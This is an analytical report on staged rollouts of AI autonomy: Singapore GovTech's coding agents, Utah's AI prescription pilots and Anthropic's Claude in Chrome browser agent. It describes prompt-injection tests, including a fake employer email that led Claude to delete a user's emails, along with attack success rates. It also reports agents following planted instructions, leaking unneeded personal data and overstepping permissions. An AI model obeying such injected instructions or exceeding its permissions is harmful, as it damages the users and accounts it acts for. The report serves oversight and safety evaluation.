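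The limit on users may have been looser than it sounds. GovTech has about 3,900 staff and deploys around 1,600 engineers across other government agencies, according to Newswav's *Singapore Builds Secure AI System for 150,000 Public Officers*. If phase one included those engineers, the agents could have worked on other agencies' software from the start, with only the limit on systems keeping them away from the riskiest software.

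GovTech does not describe how it enforced the ban on MCP. GitHub offers organisations one policy that covers MCP servers in Copilot and another that restricts Copilot to servers in a registry. But such policies can have gaps. GitHub notes that Copilot's cloud agent can reach the internet whatever the organisation's policy on web search. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns developers not to assume that a setting for one agent program protects another. GovTech had three products by April, so it needed to set the ban in each one and test it there by trying to connect a forbidden server.

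### Limiting users, tools and systems separately

The same copy of Claude Code poses a small risk when a trained engineer uses it on a test website and a large one when a new contractor uses it on a tax system connected to live records. Chang similarly says that Claude Code with a model hosted in Singapore and read-only tools poses a different risk from Copilot with an overseas model and broad access.

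The US state of Maryland sorts coding assistants mainly by product. Maryland DoIT's *AI Governance Card* approves Windsurf and Copilot, allows Cursor and Jules only in sandboxes with the chief information officer's approval, and restricts Cline for "high autonomous risk". Staff can easily see which products they may install. But an approved product can become dangerous when somebody gives it a new connection, and its label would not change.

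Separate limits let GovTech relax one while keeping the others. If problems increase after contractors join, and the tools and systems have not changed, the likely cause is something about the contractors or their training. If GovTech had added contractors, connectors and critical systems together, any of the three could have been the cause.

| Limit | Phase one | Phase two | What relaxing the limit can reveal |
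|---|---|---|---|
| Users | GovTech employees | Developers in other agencies, then outside vendors and contractors | Whether people with different training and habits supervise the agent as well |
| Tools | Built-in functions only | Approved MCP servers, starting with Figma, for GovTech developers first | What data leaves through the connection, and whether the agent obeys planted instructions |
| Systems | Lower-risk systems only | No change announced | How much damage a mistake does, and whether staff can reverse it |

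GovTech can learn little about one limit from evidence about another. A year of careful work by its engineers on low-risk systems would not show how an agent handles a malicious reply from an MCP server, because the agent received no MCP replies in phase one. The limits can also interact. Contractors may use an agent safely when it has no connectors but judge poorly what a connector should be allowed to send, so GovTech needs to test contractors using connectors even if each change went well alone.

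GovTech also classifies code by sensitivity. GovTech Singapore's *Building better, faster* (2026) confirms that the approved tools an engineer can use depend on the engineer's role and the sensitivity of the code. Chang argues that code is typically lower-risk than the data a system handles, so the two should have separate classifications. An agent could then edit the program that processes medical records without seeing any records. This argument holds only if the code contains no passwords and the development copy is separate from the live data, a separation that Lemkin's application on Replit lacked.

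### Connectors and the move to phase two

During phase one, GovTech set up central logging and monitoring and tried out a first version of its MCP Governance Framework. Developers could connect to approved MCP servers from inside a container, a packaged environment that separates the agent from the rest of the computer. GovTech then had testers attack these safeguards (red teaming) to see whether they withstood outside threats.

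Phase two was just beginning when IMDA published the account in May 2026. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. It planned to release the connectors on a separate schedule, first to its own developers and then gradually to the rest of government. A developer in another agency could therefore have an agent for some time before getting any connectors.

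Figma is a sensible first connector. A design file containing malicious instructions could still mislead the agent, but an attacker would struggle to reach live government systems through a design program. GitLab, which GovTech names as a possible later addition, is more sensitive because agencies use it to store code and to automatically test and release software. GovTech says it will choose further connectors according to user demand and risk. Demand is a good reason to review a connector early, but it doesn't show that the connector is safe.

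A list of approved connectors, or allowlist, records decisions about an agent's capabilities in a form that software can enforce. The UK's environment department, Defra, publishes one that includes connectors for Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, the code checker SonarQube and the task tracker Jira. Staff need explicit approval from a named team to use any others. This protects against unknown connectors, but approving a cloud connector does not specify whether the agent may only read the settings or also delete a database. An allowlist is safer if it specifies the permitted actions for each connector.

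Leaving the choice to individual developers would be risky, partly because they may not notice they are making it. Microsoft explains that once a developer marks a project as trusted in VS Code, MCP servers configured in that project can start without another prompt. A developer who trusts a downloaded project may therefore allow its connectors to run without realising it.

GovTech changed its design after developers found the first version cumbersome. It dropped the complex containers and self-hosted infrastructure, and now relies where possible on the sandboxes built into the coding tools and on a gateway managed by the internet company Cloudflare. This probably improves safety in one respect, since developers are less likely to avoid a system that is easy to use. But the red teaming that GovTech describes took place in phase one, on the first version, and GovTech does not say whether anyone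 attacked the new version before release. The different sandbox and the outside company's gateway are large enough changes that the old results are weak evidence of how secure the new version is.

Chang also proposes delegating approval of coding tools, with periodic reports to the centre, because the tools develop faster than central approval can keep up. This is reasonable for minor updates, but the delegation needs a limit. A report three months after the approval of a new connector to sensitive systems could come too late to prevent damage.

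GovTech does not appear to have published an update on phase two since June. GovTech Singapore's *SHIP-HATS*, a page last updated that month, advertises agentic tools on the government's shared development platform. The platform has 673 systems, but GovTech does not say how many of them use agents. At a GovTech event in May, Chang said most agencies were still experimenting with coding assistants, according to GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that the government also plans a registry of AI agents, which could eventually make it possible to count the systems that use them.

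### The evidence behind the expansion

GovTech lists three lessons from phase one. It fixed early problems such as network settings, reduced the number of approvals developers had to give, and made the connector system easier to adopt. All three changes made the agents more convenient to use. GovTech may have learned as much about the agents' mistakes, but it has not published those lessons.

GovTech has not published a pass mark for moving to phase two, a count of incidents or near misses, or a comparison with developers who worked without agents. So outsiders can't tell whether phase two began because the agents had met a standard or because enough time had passed. Even if GovTech reported that nothing had gone wrong, readers would need to know the number of sessions to interpret that result.

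Chang's essay has the closest thing to a comparison. Heavy users of Copilot submitted about twice as many code changes for review as light users. This measures output and doesn't show whether the changes were safe. Copilot may not have caused the difference, because busy engineers have more reason to use it.

GovTech could get a better comparison with little extra work because it is already adding agencies one after another. It could record security flaws, reversed changes and outages per 1,000 code changes in every agency, and compare agencies that already have coding agents with those still waiting. Choosing the order of agencies at random would make the comparison stronger, but even without that it would be more informative than anything published so far.

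The agency has been more open about computer-use agents, which it tested with Google and two other Singapore government bodies on tasks such as filling in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. In some tests, it followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. IMDA gives no rates for these failures, but another agency could still use them to decide what to test.

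### Approving one action at a time

Within GovTech's limits, developers still had to answer the agents' requests for permission. Tencent's CodeBuddy illustrates what such requests can involve. It asks before making edits, running shell commands or fetching anything from the web. For outside tools, rules determine whether it allows the action, refuses it or asks the user, and it makes an additional trust check the first time a new MCP server connects.

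Tencent lets users and organisations adjust CodeBuddy's defaults for each project. They might allow routine edits without approval in a prototype with no live credentials, but require approval more often in a project with access to secrets or live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in ordinary language. Tencent's example explains a database backup and ends with an assurance that the original database will not change and that the operation is "read-only". The command does leave the original unchanged, but it also creates a second copy of every record. The explanation mentions the copy, but a hurried reader could easily notice only the reassurance.

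Developers have good reasons to hurry through approvals. A coding agent may ask for dozens or hundreds a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and each request interrupts other work. Eventually people stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to that post, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

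A low override rate, one of IMDA's two warning signs, is hard to interpret. If only 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 990 of the 1,000, and a reviewer who never looks approves all of them. The other sign, a short response time, is more useful if the organisation takes account of what the person was approving. One second is enough to review a command that lists files, but not one that chains together five operations.

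Anthropic tested reviewers more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

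Fatigue explains the decline, but even the fresher testers missed roughly five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that a professional tool would not propose something harmful. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, so developers might do better on real systems. GovTech could find out by planting similar but harmless test requests in its own staff's work.

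People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different feature, so the figure doesn't measure safety, but it suggests that people engage with a question when it is about what they want done. Risky steps still need to be checked separately, because a plan to "repair the service" may not mention that the agent will delete it first.

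Chang describes using Claude Code on a codebase he hadn't touched for months. The agent found the right files, made the changes and ran the tests. He approved the result, then realised that he did not understand what had changed or why it worked. Neither of IMDA's warning signs would necessarily have revealed this, because a person can spend several minutes reviewing a change, approve it for plausible reasons and still be unable to fix it a week later.

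Approving individual steps is also only one way to supervise an agent. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. An organisation that measured only approvals would rate these users as careless, so it should count interruptions too.

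### Letting agents run commands without asking

GovTech responded to the burden of approvals by letting developers choose to run agents in sandboxes that the operating system enforces. An agent in a sandbox can run some commands without asking. If it deletes the wrong file, the sandbox is supposed to confine the damage to the part of the machine it covers.

When an organisation doesn't offer an official shortcut, people often take an unofficial one. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. A sandbox at least replaces a check that people were skipping with one that works even when they aren't paying attention.

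Letting an agent run commands in a sandbox is also a decision about what the agent may do. Running a shell command used to be a conditional action. Now a whole class of commands is permitted, and the safety case depends on the sandbox's boundary. The record of the decision should therefore list which folders the agent can change, which network addresses it can reach and which credentials are in the sandbox. "Commands may run in the sandbox" is too vague, because a sandbox that contains a password for a live database does little to protect that database. GovTech has not published these details. It also lets individual developers choose whether to use a sandbox, so the agency needs to set the boundary itself.

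GovTech is introducing sandboxes in the same phase as connectors, which complicate sandboxing. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but laborious to maintain, and points out that anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. An agent that can only change files on one laptop may not need approval for each command, but once it can also write to GitLab, a bad command could affect code that many teams share. Organisations should reconsider which commands need approval when they add such a connector.

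Suppliers can also change the arrangement. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces most requests for approval. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just under 90%. But the check missed 17% in an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents work for longer. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

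The default would change later for business customers on the Enterprise plan, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators first. Administrators can lock the setting for everyone in their organisation. GovTech has not said which plan or setting it uses. If it has not locked the setting, a product update could change which commands its agents run without a person's approval.

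## Utah: staged physician review for AI that prescribes

The US state of Utah publishes how many cases physicians must review before an AI system may send prescriptions to pharmacies on its own. For two of the three companies compared here, it also publishes how often the physicians have to agree with the AI. GovTech, by contrast, has not said what its coding agents had to achieve before it widened their use.

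Normally only a licensed person may prescribe. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Who signs the agreement

Utah makes these exceptions through regulatory mitigation agreements. Each one lets a named company use AI for a defined task, for a limited time, despite a law or rule that would otherwise prevent it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, negotiates the terms and signs the agreement with the company. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 2026, requires the head of the agency that regulates the activity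 to sign as well. For the prescribing pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's physicians. The state's Medical Licensing Board, a panel of physicians and physician assistants that advises the Division, is not a party to the agreements.

The law requires each agreement to specify the limits on the AI's use, the safeguards, any disclosures to consumers and the company's reporting duties. The office must audit the company regularly and may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice by 12 months.

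A company that wants an agreement submits a short proposal and then a detailed plan, typically 20 to 50 pages long. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience assess the plan, and the office tests a demonstration version of the product for weaknesses.

Patients keep the right to sue if the AI harms them. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and that the licensing standards for those physicians are "untouched". The claim about licensing standards is hard to reconcile with the state's contract with the health company Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, the Division promises not to discipline a physician merely for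 being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. With less risk to their licence, the physician has less personal reason to check the AI's work.

### What each AI may prescribe

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions around the turn of the year. A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The AI compares the details with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

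Legion Health's agreement covers only psychiatric drugs that patients already take long-term, including SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant (TechRepublic, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, April 2026).

Nolla Health's AI, which went live on 5 October 2026, also starts treatment. A patient uploads photos of their face and fills in a medical history. The AI scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and other topical medicines, and writes the prescription, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

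Each system has hard stops, conditions under which the AI must halt and either refuse the request or pass it to a person.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Renewing nearly 200 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnosing mild to moderate acne and prescribing topical drugs |
| Excluded | New prescriptions, changes to treatment, controlled substances, injectables | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics | Oral drugs, hormonal therapies, isotretinoin, controlled substances |
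| Hard stops and escalations | A newer prescription on record, conflicting information, clinical complexity, safety concerns, a request for a physician | Suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, a request for a person | Age under 18, severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding, known contraindications, organ impairment |
| Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | At first 250 patients in total; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
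| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Physician reviews a monthly sample | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |
| Agreement required | No figure in the contract | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

The office acknowledges that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. Utah offsets this by limiting Nolla to mild drugs. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, and wrongly renewing one can contribute to a serious bleed. Giving the most autonomy over treatment to the company with the least dangerous drugs seems a sensible way to begin.

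The number of patients in each of Nolla's review stages is a little uncertain. The office requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. It says a company can apply to move on only after meeting the 95% standard "across hundreds of cases", and the 100 patients in the first stage may not provide that many. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, puts the next stage at about 500 patients, but other reports say 400. Fadul's figure may include the first 100.

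### How to count to 250

Reports also disagree about Doctronic's first stage. In January 2026, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article citing Politico, said physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Doctronic's contract specifies the first 250 patients and doesn't mention classes. The office has since changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, though the office still has to approve the move.

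The change makes the evidence much more relevant. Under the old rule, most of the 250 patients might have been renewing common drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, with only a handful renewing a blood thinner. The AI could then have started renewing blood thinners on its own with almost no record of doing so. With ten groups, the new rule would require 2,500 reviewed prescriptions, and a rarely used group would stay under full review for longer. But a group can still contain very different drugs, so most of its evidence may come from its safest ones.

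Legion's thresholds do not apply to Doctronic, whose contract lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy successfully, but sets no passing scores. The office says that companies typically have to meet a numerical agreement rate and cannot advance if they miss a benchmark. Because Doctronic's contract sets no benchmark, the office has to use its discretion. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the Division can enforce the ordinary rules again.

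The World Economic Forum's form calls for a threshold set in advance. Without one, a regulator who sees 91% agreement has to decide whether that is good enough while the company waits for an answer.

### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's application cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but four of 500 urgent-care visits (99.2%). The leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Different diagnoses can lead to similar treatment, so matching the plan is the easier test. Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a drug, so the study gives little evidence of how often a renewal would be wrong, though it is a reason to run a supervised trial.

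The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. At these rates, 1,000 requests would divide as follows:

- The AI recommends renewal for 720. Physicians agree on about 655 and want more information, such as a laboratory result, on about 65.
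- The AI passes 280 to a physician. Physicians consider about 193 of these escalations appropriate and 87 overly cautious.

When physicians review every prescription in advance, they can hold back the 65 until they have what they need. In the next phase, the AI would send all 720 to pharmacies, and a physician would review the 65 only after the patient could have collected the drug. The same agreement rate would therefore carry more risk in that phase.

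A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and sided with the AI in most of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that agreement rises to 97% when approval by either physician counts. This shows that some of the disagreement comes from differences between physicians. But the procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the cases that the first had approved. It would be fairer to have two physicians independently review a random sample of all the recommendations.

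The office now expects companies to publish a similar comparison of how often physicians disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another. Without that baseline, 91% is difficult to judge. It would fail both Legion's and Nolla's standards, and even the 97% would fail Legion's. But if two careful physicians reading the same file disagree 5% of the time, no AI could be expected to agree with either of them more than 98% of the time. In that case, a company that reported 98% might have reviewers who approve whatever the AI suggests.

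The office welcomed the excess caution and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients who wait for a physician unnecessarily. But the tuned system would differ from the one the physicians had reviewed, so Doctronic should have to show that it still refers the cases that need a physician.

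An earlier status report, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements worse than "minor-to-moderate" in medical risk. Outside testers who tried to mislead the AI found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

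Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the May figures, and Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. The office has started an independent review but does not appear to have published the findings. The pilot was still in phase one in the summer of 2026. Its first 12 months ended in October, and the office does not appear to have announced an extension or a move to phase two. Part of that year passed before launch, because the term began when the parties signed. Under Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the term begins only once the product is available to customers.

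### What 250 reviews can establish

The calculation used for the invented shop's 299 correct refunds works for any number of cases. If physicians review *n* cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound, because with any higher rate, physicians would find no errors in *n* cases less than one time in twenty.

For 250 cases with no errors, the bound is 1.2%. For Nolla's first 100 patients, it would be 3%, so an AI that gets three in every hundred prescriptions wrong could still have a perfect record in Nolla's first stage.

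To score above 98% on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements, since five would put it at exactly 98%. Four disagreements are 1.6% of the requests, but the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6% by the same 95% standard. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%, Utah could allow only one disagreement in 250.

Legion's next stage is more informative. It requires agreement above 99% on 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine disagreements and puts the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 1.6%. It makes sense to apply this stricter test before the company moves to monthly samples. But physicians review these prescriptions after the AI has sent them, so patients bear the risk of errors while the state gathers evidence.

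Nolla's 95% threshold is much looser. The AI would pass with five disagreements among 100 patients, even though its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. If physicians' true rate of agreement with the AI were only 92%, it would still have about an 18% chance of passing. Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, according to Fadul, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in the company's internal tests. Ten thousand cases leave little doubt about the rate in those tests, but they can't show whether patients taking their own photographs in a badly lit bathroom will get the same results.

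All these figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble future cases. Pavelle says many Doctronic patients return for a second or third prescription. If the AI makes an error about one patient's kidney disease, it may repeat it for each of that patient's drugs, so 250 prescriptions can provide less evidence than prescriptions for 250 different patients.

The requirement that Nolla miss no hard stops is a weak test if few patients should have triggered one. If only five of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the AI stopped for all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of pregnant patients, at 95% confidence. Nolla could estimate the miss rate more precisely by inventing several hundred patients who should trigger each hard stop, including some who mention a pregnancy only in passing, and checking whether the AI stops.

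### Agreement and correctness

An agreement rate measures how often a physician would have made the same choice as the AI. Both may be wrong, especially if they worked from the same incomplete information. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered.

Suppose a patient has taken the diabetes drug metformin for years and her kidneys have recently deteriorated. She feels well and doesn't know the result of her latest blood test. The pharmacy records show regular refills and her answers raise no concerns, so the AI recommends renewal. The physician reads the same answers and agrees. The case counts towards the 91%, although seeing the blood test result might have led both to a different decision.

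Disagreement is also an imperfect measure. A physician who asks for an unnecessary test lowers the AI's score even if the AI was right. An overall rate also counts a quibble about timing the same as a missed drug interaction. Doctronic's risk grades help with this, though an outside physician should assign them.

Physicians may also tire of reviewing, as Claude Code's users did. Nolla's two-physician rule helps only if each physician decides without seeing the other's answer, and preferably before seeing the AI's.

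### Rare and severe harm

Even a perfectly measured agreement rate would not show whether the AI is safe, because the worst outcomes may be very rare. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 leads to a serious injury that a careful physician would have prevented. The chance of seeing at least one such injury is about 2.5% in 250 renewals and about 12% in 1,250. To put the upper bound on the injury rate at one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 renewals with no such injury.

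Monthly samples won't reliably find these cases either. If the AI approved 10,000 renewals in a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Samples are better at detecting a general decline in quality.

The injury may also come weeks after the review. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company. The state would learn more by checking patients' later hospital or insurance records and comparing them with those of similar patients whose own physicians renewed their drugs.

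That comparison would also count the harm the AI prevents. People who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Most of those deaths have little to do with expired prescriptions, since Pavelle himself attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the medicine. Still, requiring 30,000 supervised renewals first would delay any benefit. It makes more sense to start with drugs whose worst effects are mild, and to require tests on invented dangerous cases before adding other drugs.

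In Nolla and similar pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. It also pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns the system to full physician review. A single event is weak evidence of how often such events happen, but returning to full review takes only some of the company's physician time, and continuing independent prescribing could injure another patient.

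### The medical board's call for suspension

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension. The signers had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because a physician has to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, they argued, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

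The state refused the next day. The directors of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had assessed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggested changes. The directors said that the AI asks about the matters the board had raised, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

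The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, because a physician could still stop a bad renewal. It does less to address the board's wider concern, because phase one is meant to test whether that physician's role can be reduced. The directors wrote that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care", which was one of the things the pilot was supposed to test. Their promise to act on missed benchmarks was also vague, because the contract contains no numerical benchmarks.

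In a letter in May, the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) raised the same concern about later phases, warning that human review would become episodic. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that a company can change a tool substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, if the system proves safe. The contract bars the company from offering services outside its approved proposal, but the office's director can amend that proposal in writing after consulting the Division, and the board has no vote on amendments.

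### The dispute over health records

Critics of the pilot also objected that Doctronic did not require access to a patient's electronic health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a health record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses the patient forgot to mention, and a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the AI office considered three options: forbidding renewals unless Doctronic retrieved the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment; requiring Doctronic to recommend one of those two steps and record the reason if the patient declined both; or leaving the rules alone. It recommended the second.

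The office argued mainly that many human prescribers don't have the full record either. Emergency physicians often rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never seen, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

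The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past records are also most useful in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have. A pharmacist's emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, while Doctronic's AI can approve 90 days.

The office also argues, less convincingly, that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum calls for laboratory results on file for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. Metformin is also on the list, and the office names it as a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. Phase one review doesn't solve this problem, because the reviewing physician may not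 have the test results either.

The memorandum's proposals for individual drugs are stronger than its general rule. It would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients renewing one of the three clot-preventing drugs would first answer questions about bleeding and planned surgery, and a physician would review any worrying answers. They would get 30 days' supply at first, see a physician at about day 90, and have a physician's review twice a year after that. These rules require the most checking where missing information is most dangerous, and a patient renewing an allergy tablet would not need a blood test.

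The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It asked the company not to apply its general limit on damages (the greater of $200 or six months' fees) to the AI's renewal decisions.

It is unclear how much of this took effect. The office's FAQ lists the contract changes as the new way of counting to 250 and the removal of flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. The list does not include the health-record rule or the extra checks on blood thinners.

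Later pilots reflect the criticism more clearly. August AI, which will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, has an agreement that includes better access to health records and a drug list sorted by risk, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The office and the medical board now have a joint working group. Nolla met with the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

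## Anthropic's browser agent: release tied to attack tests

Utah set its terms for one company at a time, each with a defined list of drugs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a browser agent but cannot list the tasks customers will give it. The agent, Claude in Chrome, is an extension that reads web pages, clicks, types and fills in forms, using accounts the customer is already logged in to. Anthropic can't supervise this work and doesn't know what the accounts contain. It sets some limits for every customer and leaves others to users and company administrators. When Anthropic made the extension generally available, its main evidence was a set of tests of how well the agent resisted prompt injection.

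### The pilot and its attack test

A browser agent is exposed to prompt injection because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in much the same form. It has to work out from context which words are instructions and which are only text to read.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, from August 2025, describes a test in which Claude wrongly followed instructions in a fake email. Testers posed as the user's employer and wrote that emails needed to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails while processing the inbox.

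Anthropic ran 123 such test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The safeguards included revised standing instructions to the model, blocks on some kinds of website and early versions of software that detects suspicious instructions. The success rate fell from 35.7% to zero on a separate "challenge" set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions in a tab's title.

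All these tests used an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude took most actions without asking the user. In the default mode, it asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

Anthropic judged this good enough for a pilot with 1,000 volunteers on Max, one of its more expensive plans, and asked for people whose work was not sensitive or safety-critical. It wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely. It argued that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of real browsing, so it needed real users to find out which protections worked.

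The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. The figure overstates the risk to a pilot user who kept the default settings and read every request, but Anthropic's later study with paid testers showed that many people miss dangerous requests.

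### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* show how access and autonomy grew together during 2025:

- **26 August:** the first 1,000 Max users.
- **16 September:** 10,000 Max users. Claude could now continue a long task while the user looked at another tab.
- **29 September:** everyone left on the Max waiting list. Claude could work across several tabs at once.
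- **24 November:** all Max subscribers. Claude could run tasks on a schedule, or carry out a whole workflow after the user approved a plan.
- **18 December:** all paid plans, with new controls for company administrators.

General release followed on 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began. The term "general release" is slightly uncertain, because the product was still labelled a beta in some places. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) reported that the help centre and the Chrome Web Store still used that label the next day, and Anthropic's safety guide still used it in November.

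Unlike GovTech, Anthropic repeatedly added users and let the agent do more on the same day, so the cause of any rise in problems would have been harder to identify. In September, Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold after only three weeks, and the release notes include no new attack rate to justify the expansion.

Claude in Chrome's default model changed to Sonnet 4.5 in late September and to the smaller Haiku 4.5 in mid-October, for speed. Resistance to prompt injection varies widely between models, so each switch was a reason to repeat the attack test and publish the result. Users could change the model back, but few would have known that their choice also affected security.

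### What Claude in Chrome may do

Some of the pilot's limits have survived and others have loosened.

| | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sites and sites with pirated content | Blocked | Blocked |
| Financial sites | Blocked | Open if the user gives permission |
| Ordinary clicks and typing | User controls access site by site; autonomous mode is an experiment | Software checks each action; this is the default in the newer side panel |
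| Purchases | User confirms | Prohibited, according to the permissions guide |
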